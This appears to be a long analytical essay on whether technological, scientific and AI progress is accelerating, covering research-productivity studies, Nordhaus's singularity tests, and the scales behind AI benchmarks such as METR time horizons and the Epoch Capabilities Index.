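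The two sets of results are compatible, and Farmer worked on both. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be an approximation that works for fifty years or less. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews earlier work and concludes that individual technologies improve exponentially over the long term, and that the S-curves people often report are short segments of noisy exponentials. Its evidence includes a 2006 study by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, but Nagy and colleagues rejected the exponential using the same data. The same data can therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether researchers only fit a straight line to the logarithms or also test whether the line bends.

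### The effort behind the trends

A constant rate of improvement may still take more and more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper that appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, measured how much. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

They divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers to get the effective number of researchers. Dividing by the general price level instead would create a spurious decline in research productivity, because technology raises researchers' pay along with other incomes, so the same real spending employs fewer researchers.

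For Moore's law they treat the growth rate as constant, at 35% a year compounded continuously, or 41% from one year to the next. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on whose research spending is counted. A narrow count, which weights each firm's research by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, gives an eightfold fall, and a broad count gives a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

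The table gives some of their other results.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize yields, research on seeds | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold fall |
| Maize yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold fall |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold rise |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold fall |
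| Years of life saved from cancer, per publication | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold fall |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold fall |
| US firms, sales growth over three decades | since 1980 | 4-fold | 9-fold fall |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold fall |

Among the crops, research productivity fell in every case except cotton when crop protection research is included. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, but the years of life saved per clinical trial then dropped from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one by 2006. The productivity of drug research recovered somewhat after 2007.

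The whole-economy figure indicates that research has become harder overall, not only within each field. If the opening of new fields, from the engine to the semiconductor to gene editing, had kept research from getting harder overall, productivity growth should have risen with the number of researchers. Instead, it fell by nearly half. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that the number of people opening new fields stayed constant while all the extra researchers went into improving old ones. They think this is unlikely, and it would be odd for a growing research community to put none of its extra researchers into opening new fields.

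All these falls in research productivity, except those for drugs and medicine, are calculated from percentage improvements. Bloom and colleagues remark that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For chips, research productivity rises if progress is measured by the number of transistors added instead of the percentage increase. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times, so the number that engineers added each year rose about three-million-fold. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each one added about 165,000 times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971.

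Counting absolute gains instead of percentages avoids the fall in research productivity only for things that have grown enormously. Maize yields roughly doubled, so counting extra bushels turns the 52-fold fall into one of about 25-fold. Bloom and colleagues already count life expectancy in years, because it has never grown exponentially. American life expectancy rose by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by 1.8 per decade since 1950. Female life expectancy in whichever country leads the world has risen by a steady 2.4 years per decade since 1840.

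Thorstad uses these findings to argue against the singularity hypothesis. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. He adds that American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Those dollars are adjusted for prices but not wages, which makes the fall look steeper. If research on chips, drugs and crops all gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, he argues, we should expect the same of research on improving artificial agents.

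Other economists question whether ideas have become scarce. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) measured research output by patents instead of growth. Firms obtained more patents per unit of research than before, and patents raised a firm's productivity about as much as they used to, but the growth that patents did not account for declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

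This seriously challenges the firm-level results, which use sales growth as a proxy for ideas, because sales growth can slow for many other reasons. It hardly affects the results for chips and crops, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology itself. Patents are also a doubtful measure of invention, since firms can file more of them without inventing more, by splitting one invention into several claims or following trends in legal practice.

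### Whether science advances in a straight line

Some writers hold that scientific progress has not accelerated even in the absolute sense. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher claimed in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that first-rate findings grow with the logarithm of the effort that goes into a field:

F = K·log R

where F is the number of first-rate findings so far and R is the total effort. If raising the total from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years brought ten great discoveries, the next ten require a total of 100,000. As Cotton-Barratt explains, Rescher got there by working backwards. He observed that first-rate discoveries came at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, and deduced the logarithm from those two trends. The formula is therefore no independent evidence for the steady pace. It does have a consequence that one could test, which is that discoveries become rarer as soon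 as effort stops growing exponentially. In nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, a logarithm fits the number of first-rate contributors fairly well, except in the early phase of each discipline, when returns were better and closer to a square root.

The AI researcher François Chollet similarly argued in a blog post, *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), that exponentially growing resources only compensate for the growing difficulty of discovery, so progress is linear. The number of scientists doubled about every fifty years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew about tenfold in fifty years. Yet physics did not advance fifty times as much between 1940 and 1990 as in the fifty years before, and may have advanced less. Computers became about a million times faster between 1960 and 2012, but many of the best algorithms in use in 2012 dated from the 1960s and 1970s.

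Chollet's model contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each and pick the discoveries that give them the most impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decrease, but an exponential falls by the same proportion at each step, and here the first drop is 61% and the second 21%. About fifty researchers exhaust the pool of discoveries, so if each generation is twice as large as the last, nothing remains after the sixth. Linear progress then requires new fields to open at a steady rate, which Chollet argues from the same kind of model. He also applied the model to an AI that does AI research, whose progress dwindles unless its computing resources grow exponentially.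 He said he had no data and told readers to take the model as something from "a random blog".

The observation behind the model is more convincing than the model itself. Few physicists would say that their subject has moved fifty times faster since 1940. But linear progress in science is compatible with exponential progress in technology, because the two are often measured in different units. If every first-rate finding makes some technology 10% better, a steady flow of findings improves it exponentially. Bloom and colleagues choose their unit of ideas so that a constant flow of ideas produces exponential growth. On their scale, Moore's law is linear progress, because each doubling counts the same, even though it comes from a larger group of engineers than the last. Rescher, Chollet and an admirer of Moore's law could therefore agree on every fact about the semiconductor industry and still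 disagree on whether its progress has accelerated.

A more recent debate concerns the kind of findings scientists make. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, scoring each from −1 to +1 by how later works cite it. The score is higher when later works cite it without citing the earlier work it built on, which it has presumably replaced, and lower when they cite both, which means it has consolidated that work. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field.

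The critics mostly attack the measure. Reference lists have become longer, so a later author is more likely to cite at least one of a paper's predecessors, which lowers the paper's score regardless of its content. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found a worse problem with missing data. A paper whose references are missing from the database automatically gets the maximum score because it has no recorded predecessors, and such gaps are more common in old records. When these papers are excluded, most of the decline disappears. Park's group replied that some decline remains after they allow for missing references.

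Even an undisputed decline in average disruptiveness would be little evidence about the speed of progress. The average can fall because scientists publish more routine papers, and Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed about constant. That resembles Rescher's steady flow of first-rate findings. Decades of consolidating improvements in chips have also produced one of the fastest trends on record.

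### Falling research productivity and accelerating output

Roodman accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but considers the conflict with accelerating growth "somewhat more apparent than real". If research productivity halves while research effort quadruples, technology grows twice as fast, and the extra output can pay for the extra researchers.

A blog post, *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, takes the same position on historical grounds. Ideas get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and over the long run the second effect has been stronger. On this view, the slowdown of the past fifty years is an exception to the long-run trend.

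Whether the combination is realistic depends on how steeply research productivity falls as technology improves. Bloom and colleagues model research productivity as proportional to A^(−β), where A is the level of technology. For Moore's law β is 0.2, their lowest estimate apart from the exceptional case of cotton. Each doubling made the next one only about 15% harder, but chip research got harder quickly because chips improved so quickly. With a constant number of researchers, the doubling time would rise from two years to eight after ten doublings. For the US economy β is 3.4, so each doubling of technology makes further percentage growth more than ten times as hard.

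Jones's φ equals 1 − β, which gives −2.4 for the economy. This lies between two thresholds for a blow-up in Kremer's model: −2 with a land share of one third, and −9 with capital and a land share of one tenth. Roodman's reply therefore works only if fixed resources such as land matter little in production.

His argument establishes that the decline in research productivity can't refute an acceleration over the past ten thousand years. It describes the recent past less well. American research effort grew by 4.3% a year from the 1930s to the 2000s, faster than the population and over a longer period than most of the series here cover, but productivity growth still fell.

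### Nordhaus's tests

If modern technology were carrying the economy towards a singularity, national statistics should show signs of it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; published in a journal in 2021), Nordhaus worked out which signs to look for. He first points out that cheap computing need not make the whole economy grow faster, because the economy "does not run on bits alone". People need physical goods such as food, and production also takes labour, energy and materials.

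The outcome depends on how easily producers can replace those other inputs with information. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below one, computers become so cheap that they account for a shrinking part of costs, and growth depends on whatever is still scarce, such as labour. If it is above one, firms use more and more computing in place of everything else, and capital's share of income approaches 100%. Information capital then produces more information capital. With its productivity rising at a rate h and a fixed share of output going into investment, the growth rate of output eventually follows

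growth rate = h + k·e^(ht)

where k is a constant. Growth speeds up without limit, but output stays finite at every date, so this is a double exponential like Kurzweil's and has no blow-up date. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10% a year. For decades little seemed to happen, and after about 70 years growth went off the chart. Wages rose as well, by 200% a year in year 80, although workers received a vanishing share of the total.

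He first checked whether consumers spent a growing share of their income on the goods that get cheaper fastest, which would raise overall growth. In American data on 89 kinds of spending since 1929, spending shifted slightly away from these goods, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then applied six tests to production.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data up to about 2015 | Result |
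|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | close to 1, too uncertain to say which side | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | negative |
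| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | yes, mainly through intellectual property | positive |
| Unmeasured progress in computing is raising productivity in other industries | no broad rise | negative |

The last test addresses the complaint that statistics miss Silicon Valley's output. If other industries were using computers much better than the official figures suggest, their measured productivity should have risen sharply, and it did not. Nordhaus also used the two positive tests to estimate when a singularity would begin, which he defined as the point when the economy grows by 20% a year. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital's share of income is about 80%. At the recent pace, the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to become that dominant.

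These dates are the weakest part of the paper. They come from extending a straight line, but in Nordhaus's own model the important quantities change slowly for a long time and then fast. An observer in year 40 of his simulation who used the same method would also have put the singularity too far in the future. Capital's share can also rise because of house prices or market power, as he partly acknowledges. The negative results are more solid, because rising productivity growth is the one sign that must eventually appear in every version of an economic singularity, and it had not appeared by 2014.

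Data that end in 2014 cannot show any acceleration that came later with the spread of AI. Newer figures could also miss one that began in the past year or two, because productivity fluctuates from quarter to quarter and statisticians revise them.

### Faster code and longer queues

Nordhaus's point about poor substitution also applies within a company, where AI can speed up one step of the work far more than the whole.

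Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a software release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while design, review and testing take as long as before. Each release then takes 77% of the earlier time, so a team can produce 30% more releases in the same period. If AI wrote the code instantly, the team could produce only 56% more. The 180% increase in coding speed therefore overstates the acceleration of software development as measured by releases.

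The same could happen in science. If AI helps researchers think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, the queue of untested hypotheses grows. Science would then appear to speed up if measured by new hypotheses, but the number tested could stay flat until laboratories can run experiments faster.

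## Measures of AI capability and of its speed-up

Chip makers have counted transistors for sixty years, but tests of AI systems rarely stay useful for more than a few years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this makes trends hard to see, because models soon reach top marks on a test and their scores can't be compared with those on the harder test that replaces it. Researchers mainly report AI progress as percentage scores on single tests, as indices that combine many tests, or as the length of the tasks a system can complete.

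### Percentage scores

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that real clients paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

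| | Best agent, October 2025 | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2 | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 2.5% | 21% | 41.3% | 18.5 points | 20.3 points |
| Successes per 100 failures | 2.6 | 27 | 70 | 10-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Log-odds | −3.66 | −1.32 | −0.35 | 2.34 | 0.97 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The second step is slightly larger than the first in percentage points but less than half as large in log-odds. A client with a hundred projects to assign would care about percentage points, because each point is one more finished project. Test designers often prefer log-odds, for reasons explained below with the indices.

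Opus 5.5 came out around the end of September 2026, about eleven months after the first result, and Fable 5.2 followed about six weeks later. On these dates, the second step was faster on both scales, at about 15 percentage points a month against 1.7, and 0.7 log-odds a month against 0.2. But Anthropic's table compares selected models and doesn't show when an agent first reached 21%. If an earlier model reached that score between late April and late July, progress sped up in percentage points but slowed down in log-odds.

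Percentage scores also have a floor and a ceiling. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when people could solve all its environments and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. The test was too hard to measure progress before spring 2026, and scores with the adapted setup can no longer rise.

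Steady improvement produces an S-shaped curve between a test's floor and ceiling. If a system's log-odds of answering correctly rise through −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, its score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The gains are about 10, 38, 38 and 10 points, so progress seems to accelerate and then slow down. An early surge on a new test is therefore weak evidence that AI progress has sped up, and a slowdown near the top is equally weak evidence that it has stopped.

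### Indices that join many tests

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can compare models that took different tests. Such indices rest on a statistical model from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built to be comparable with the ECI. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

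p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. The log-odds of a correct answer are a(θ − b), so equal gains in ability add equal amounts to the log-odds on any given question. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores at once.

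The formula fixes θ only up to a choice of zero and unit. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it would make no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable. Differences are comparable, which makes the index an interval scale, but only if one accepts the S-shaped curve in the formula. We can see what depends on it by writing φ for e^θ and β for e^b. The same formula becomes

p = φ^a / (φ^a + β^a)

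Both versions predict the same scores, so no test result can distinguish between them. But if θ rises linearly, φ grows exponentially.

Simplicity constrains the choice of scale. In the first version, the curves for easy and hard questions have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. Most other rescalings of θ would make the shapes differ, and anyone proposing one would have to explain why a more complicated set of curves is better. This argument rests on simplifying the curves for many questions at once, whereas a theorist with a single historical curve has only that curve to simplify.

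By this measure, AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines met in April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The size and date of the speed-up are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date covers 17 months. In resampled data, the two-line model outperformed a single straight line 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the penalty for its extra parameters.

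In April 2026 Epoch tested eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the mathematics index, METR's time horizons, and an index from the WeirdML coding test. It fitted each curve to early data and checked how well it predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on the first three measures. Two straight lines described it best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, though it also had only about a year of data from before the change.

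Epoch's update from September 2026 suggests that the speed-up in 2024 was followed by two years of steady progress at the new pace on this index. The record scores of reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, in a nearly straight line. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, within a point of the line. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Epoch had collected its data. The line reaches 166 in late September.

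A single index also combines abilities that vary separately. Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 has a lower overall score but leads in software engineering with 167. These measures rely mainly on tests with checkable answers, and companies train their models on similar problems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

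### Task length in human hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and a system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, and the system itself may finish in minutes or fail at once.

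*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR first timed experts on three sets of software and research tasks, the shortest of which took about a second and the longest many hours. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next steps, each model then attempted each task around eight times, and METR fitted a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. For a model with horizon h and a task that takes a person t hours, the curve is

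p = h^k / (h^k + t^k)

where k measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the second version of the index formula, with human time in place of estimated difficulty. The clock therefore supplies the unit and the zero that the ECI lacks, and the horizon is a ratio scale.

The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, which implies a k of about 0.8. A model with that k would still succeed about 13% of the time on tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

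*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) lists the horizons of several leading models. The last column below is calculated from those horizons and the models' release dates. For GPT-6 Astra, the calculation uses the estimate of about a work week from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
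|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | about 40 hours | 4 to 5 months |

METR's first paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. A forum post also titled *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, based on models from 2024 and 2025, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal, citing The Information, gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months.

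The growth rate has therefore about doubled compared with the trend since 2019, which makes the whole series superexponential, but the rate has barely changed since 2024. The horizon and the ECI both show this pattern.

A single model's result is a poor guide to short-term changes in the trend. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection and too few remained to find its limit. The doubling time since GPT-5 is about eight months if the true figure is 5 hours and six weeks if it is 66. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the human times for these are estimates, which weakens the main advantage of measuring in hours.

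The tasks also come almost entirely from software and research, and a computer can check most of the answers. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass a well-known automated test. If models improve faster at passing tests than at writing acceptable code, the horizon overstates their progress at software work.

### Infinite horizons

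A time horizon can become infinite without a remarkable change in the system behind it. If an AI agent makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate λ per hour's worth of work, it completes a task of t hours with probability e^(−λt), and its 50% horizon is ln 2/λ. If engineers reduce λ by two percentage points a year, the horizon becomes infinite when λ reaches zero.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
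| Fatal mistakes per hour of work | 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| 50% horizon, hours | 6.9 | 8.7 | 11.6 | 17.3 | 34.7 | infinite |

The failure rate falls linearly while the horizon grows hyperbolically. In practice the rate will probably stay above zero, but the horizon can also become infinite if the agent learns to notice and repair its mistakes, so that longer tasks no longer carry a greater risk of failure. A competent professional who, given time, could finish more than half of all assignments of any length would also have an infinite horizon. The term means only that task length is no longer an obstacle. A system with an infinite horizon could still be slow, and could still fail at everything that people can't do.

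This gives forecasters a reason to expect superexponential growth in the horizon even if they don't expect it in capability. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, drew on a model that includes such growth in the horizon. In one version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. One argument for this assumption is that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

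The forecast depends largely on how much less time each doubling is assumed to take than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, all future doublings together take 4/0.1 = 40 months, whether the horizon today is a minute or a month. With a 5% reduction, they take 80 months.

We can roughly estimate the size of the reduction from past data. In the METR figures that Epoch reproduces, GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2.4 seconds in November 2019, and reaching Opus 4.6's horizon took about 14 doublings over 75 months. If we run the 10% rule backwards from a doubling time of four months, those 14 doublings should have taken 135 months. A reduction of about 4% reproduces the 75 months and puts the infinite horizon more than eight years away instead of a little over three. The growth rate could have started to rise only recently, as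 *AI 2027* assumes, but then the older data can't support the rule.

In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted METR's figure of 25 minutes for GPT-5's 80% horizon, up from 20 for the previous best model. Another commenter replied that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* required four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5.2, released that December, had a 50% horizon of about six hours. If the ratio between its two horizons was the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was a little over one hour, well short of four hours.

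Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds evidence from real work. In OpenAI's data on the use of AI in its own research, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He argues that tests favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark. His data is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because it covers only four months and leaves out Anthropic, which has published too little detail. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws the opposite conclusion based on Anthropic's results, which he considers several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Both could be right, because Naam looks at the length of tasks and Zvi at how much AI speeds up research.

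Epoch compared eight curves, including a hyperbola, and several accelerating curves predicted the horizon about as well as the best one did. But Epoch fitted the curves to the logarithm of the horizon, so in its hyperbola the logarithm grows like 1/(T − t). The test didn't include ordinary hyperbolic growth, as in the equation for world population, where the quantity itself grows like 1/(T − t) and its logarithm grows far more slowly, like −ln(T − t).

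The most candid attempt to date the singularity from AI data is half a joke. Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, published in early 2026, fits the curve

y = k/(T − t) + c

to five series: scores on the MMLU knowledge test, the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model, the gaps between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. When he fitted all five with a common blow-up date T, the best date was always the latest one he allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant blow-up date is almost a straight line, and a straight line fitted well enough.

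Pedersen then looked for a best date in each series separately. Only the count of papers had one, a Tuesday in 2034. When he corrected three wrong MMLU scores, the date stayed the same to the millisecond, because the other four series had no influence on it. He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate and that people's excitement is accelerating.

The joke is an effective criticism of singularity dates, but the conclusion about machines depends on the scales he used. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they can't keep following a hyperbola. He took the logarithm of text per dollar before fitting, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth. The series on AI-written code has two data points, which any curve with two free constants fits perfectly.

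### Breaks that survive a change of scale

Since the ECI depends on an assumed curve, one might suspect that a different curve would remove the acceleration of 2024. For a gradual acceleration that is a real danger, but an abrupt change of speed is much safer. Suppose y is the index and z = f(y) is any smooth rescaling that keeps the order of models. By the chain rule, z′ = f′(y)·y′. Just before and just after the break y has the same value, so f′(y) is the same as well, and it cancels out of the ratio:

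z′(after)/z′(before) = y′(after)/y′(before)

If the index suddenly starts to rise 1.85 times as fast, so does every smooth function of it. Removing the break would require a scale that bends at exactly the level models had reached in April 2024, and nobody has a reason to choose such a scale.

The protection is only as good as the evidence that the change was abrupt. Epoch's interval for the date is 17 months wide, and a gradual speed-up over that period would depend on the scale again. Reasoning models also began with a jump, of nearly five points on the ECI, so the slopes before and after belong to slightly different levels. (The jump itself survives any change of scale that preserves order.)

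The same reasoning can test whether different measures track the same thing. If the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon were both smooth functions of one underlying capability, growth in both would speed up on the same date and by the same factor. Epoch found that growth sped up by 85% in April 2024 for the ECI and by 40% in October 2024 for the logarithm of the horizon. These estimates are compatible because their uncertainty intervals are wide, but they do not match precisely.

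When growth speeds up gradually, whether the speed-up appears depends on the scale. The halving of the horizon's doubling time would disappear on a scale that compressed long tasks strongly enough, for instance one that counted going from a day to a week as a smaller achievement than going from one minute to seven. But anyone who proposed such a scale would no longer be using hours as the unit of progress, and would need to explain what replaces them.

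### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most recent claim of acceleration concerns one company, Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. METR (2026) concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

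The main public evidence of a speed-up is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to the passages Zvi reproduces, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The documentation for an earlier Anthropic model gave an estimate of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

A ratio of two speeds is meaningful only on an interval scale, where every point represents the same amount of progress. The ratio of 1.9 therefore depends more on the assumed curve than an abrupt break would. The speed-up would disappear if each point gained since October 2025 were worth only about half as much as each point gained before. That distortion would be large but not absurd, since the newer points come from different and harder tests.

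Epoch's public scores give a rough check. The score of Anthropic's best model rose from 126.5 at the end of February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 by June 2026, or 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. If the second period is extended to mid-August, the factor drops to 1.4, because Anthropic released no better model to the public in the meantime. Some of the gain came from catching up with other companies. From September to June, Anthropic's best score rose by 15.6 points, while the record across all companies rose by 12.5. This helps explain how Anthropic could speed up while the industry record stayed close to a straight line.

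The rest of the evidence is mostly secret. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to say which of them relied on removed material, so outsiders know which conclusions they cannot fully check.

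Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

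An industry's revenue growth can also accelerate when no single company's does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company with revenue of 90 grows 3.5-fold every year and another with revenue of 10 grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The total's growth rate rises only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

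### More inputs or more progress per input

AI capability can rise faster because companies use more resources or because they use them more efficiently. The acceleration of 2024 came from both. Epoch points out that several things changed within a few months: models began to reason in writing before answering, companies used far more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and they used more computing power for each answer. Comparing a model that reasons for minutes with one that answers at once therefore partly measures the extra computing power. Growth from this source lasts only as long as companies can keep increasing the computing power they use.

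METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. This implies that the other sources of progress sped up by more than the overall factor of 1.9. For example, if growing compute had accounted for half of the earlier progress and continued to contribute at the same pace, the contribution from other sources must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4, nearly threefold, for the total to rise from 1 to 1.9. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty.

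Whether that counts as progress per input depends on how one classifies AI labour. If a thousand AI agents help with research that ten people used to do, the ten people have become more productive, but total research effort has also grown greatly, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it could be falling. Measures of output per person can also exaggerate the gain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, but METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies only that individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

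Some newer tests measure progress per unit of input directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so a model's programming skill could not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each problem. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

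With a doubling time of three months, efficiency grows 16-fold a year, and the models would have overtaken the best experts around June 2026. Compute has a unit and a true zero, so both the 2.3 figure and the doubling time are meaningful. But a constant doubling time means a constant growth rate, and the record covers only about three doublings, too few to show whether the doubling time is changing.

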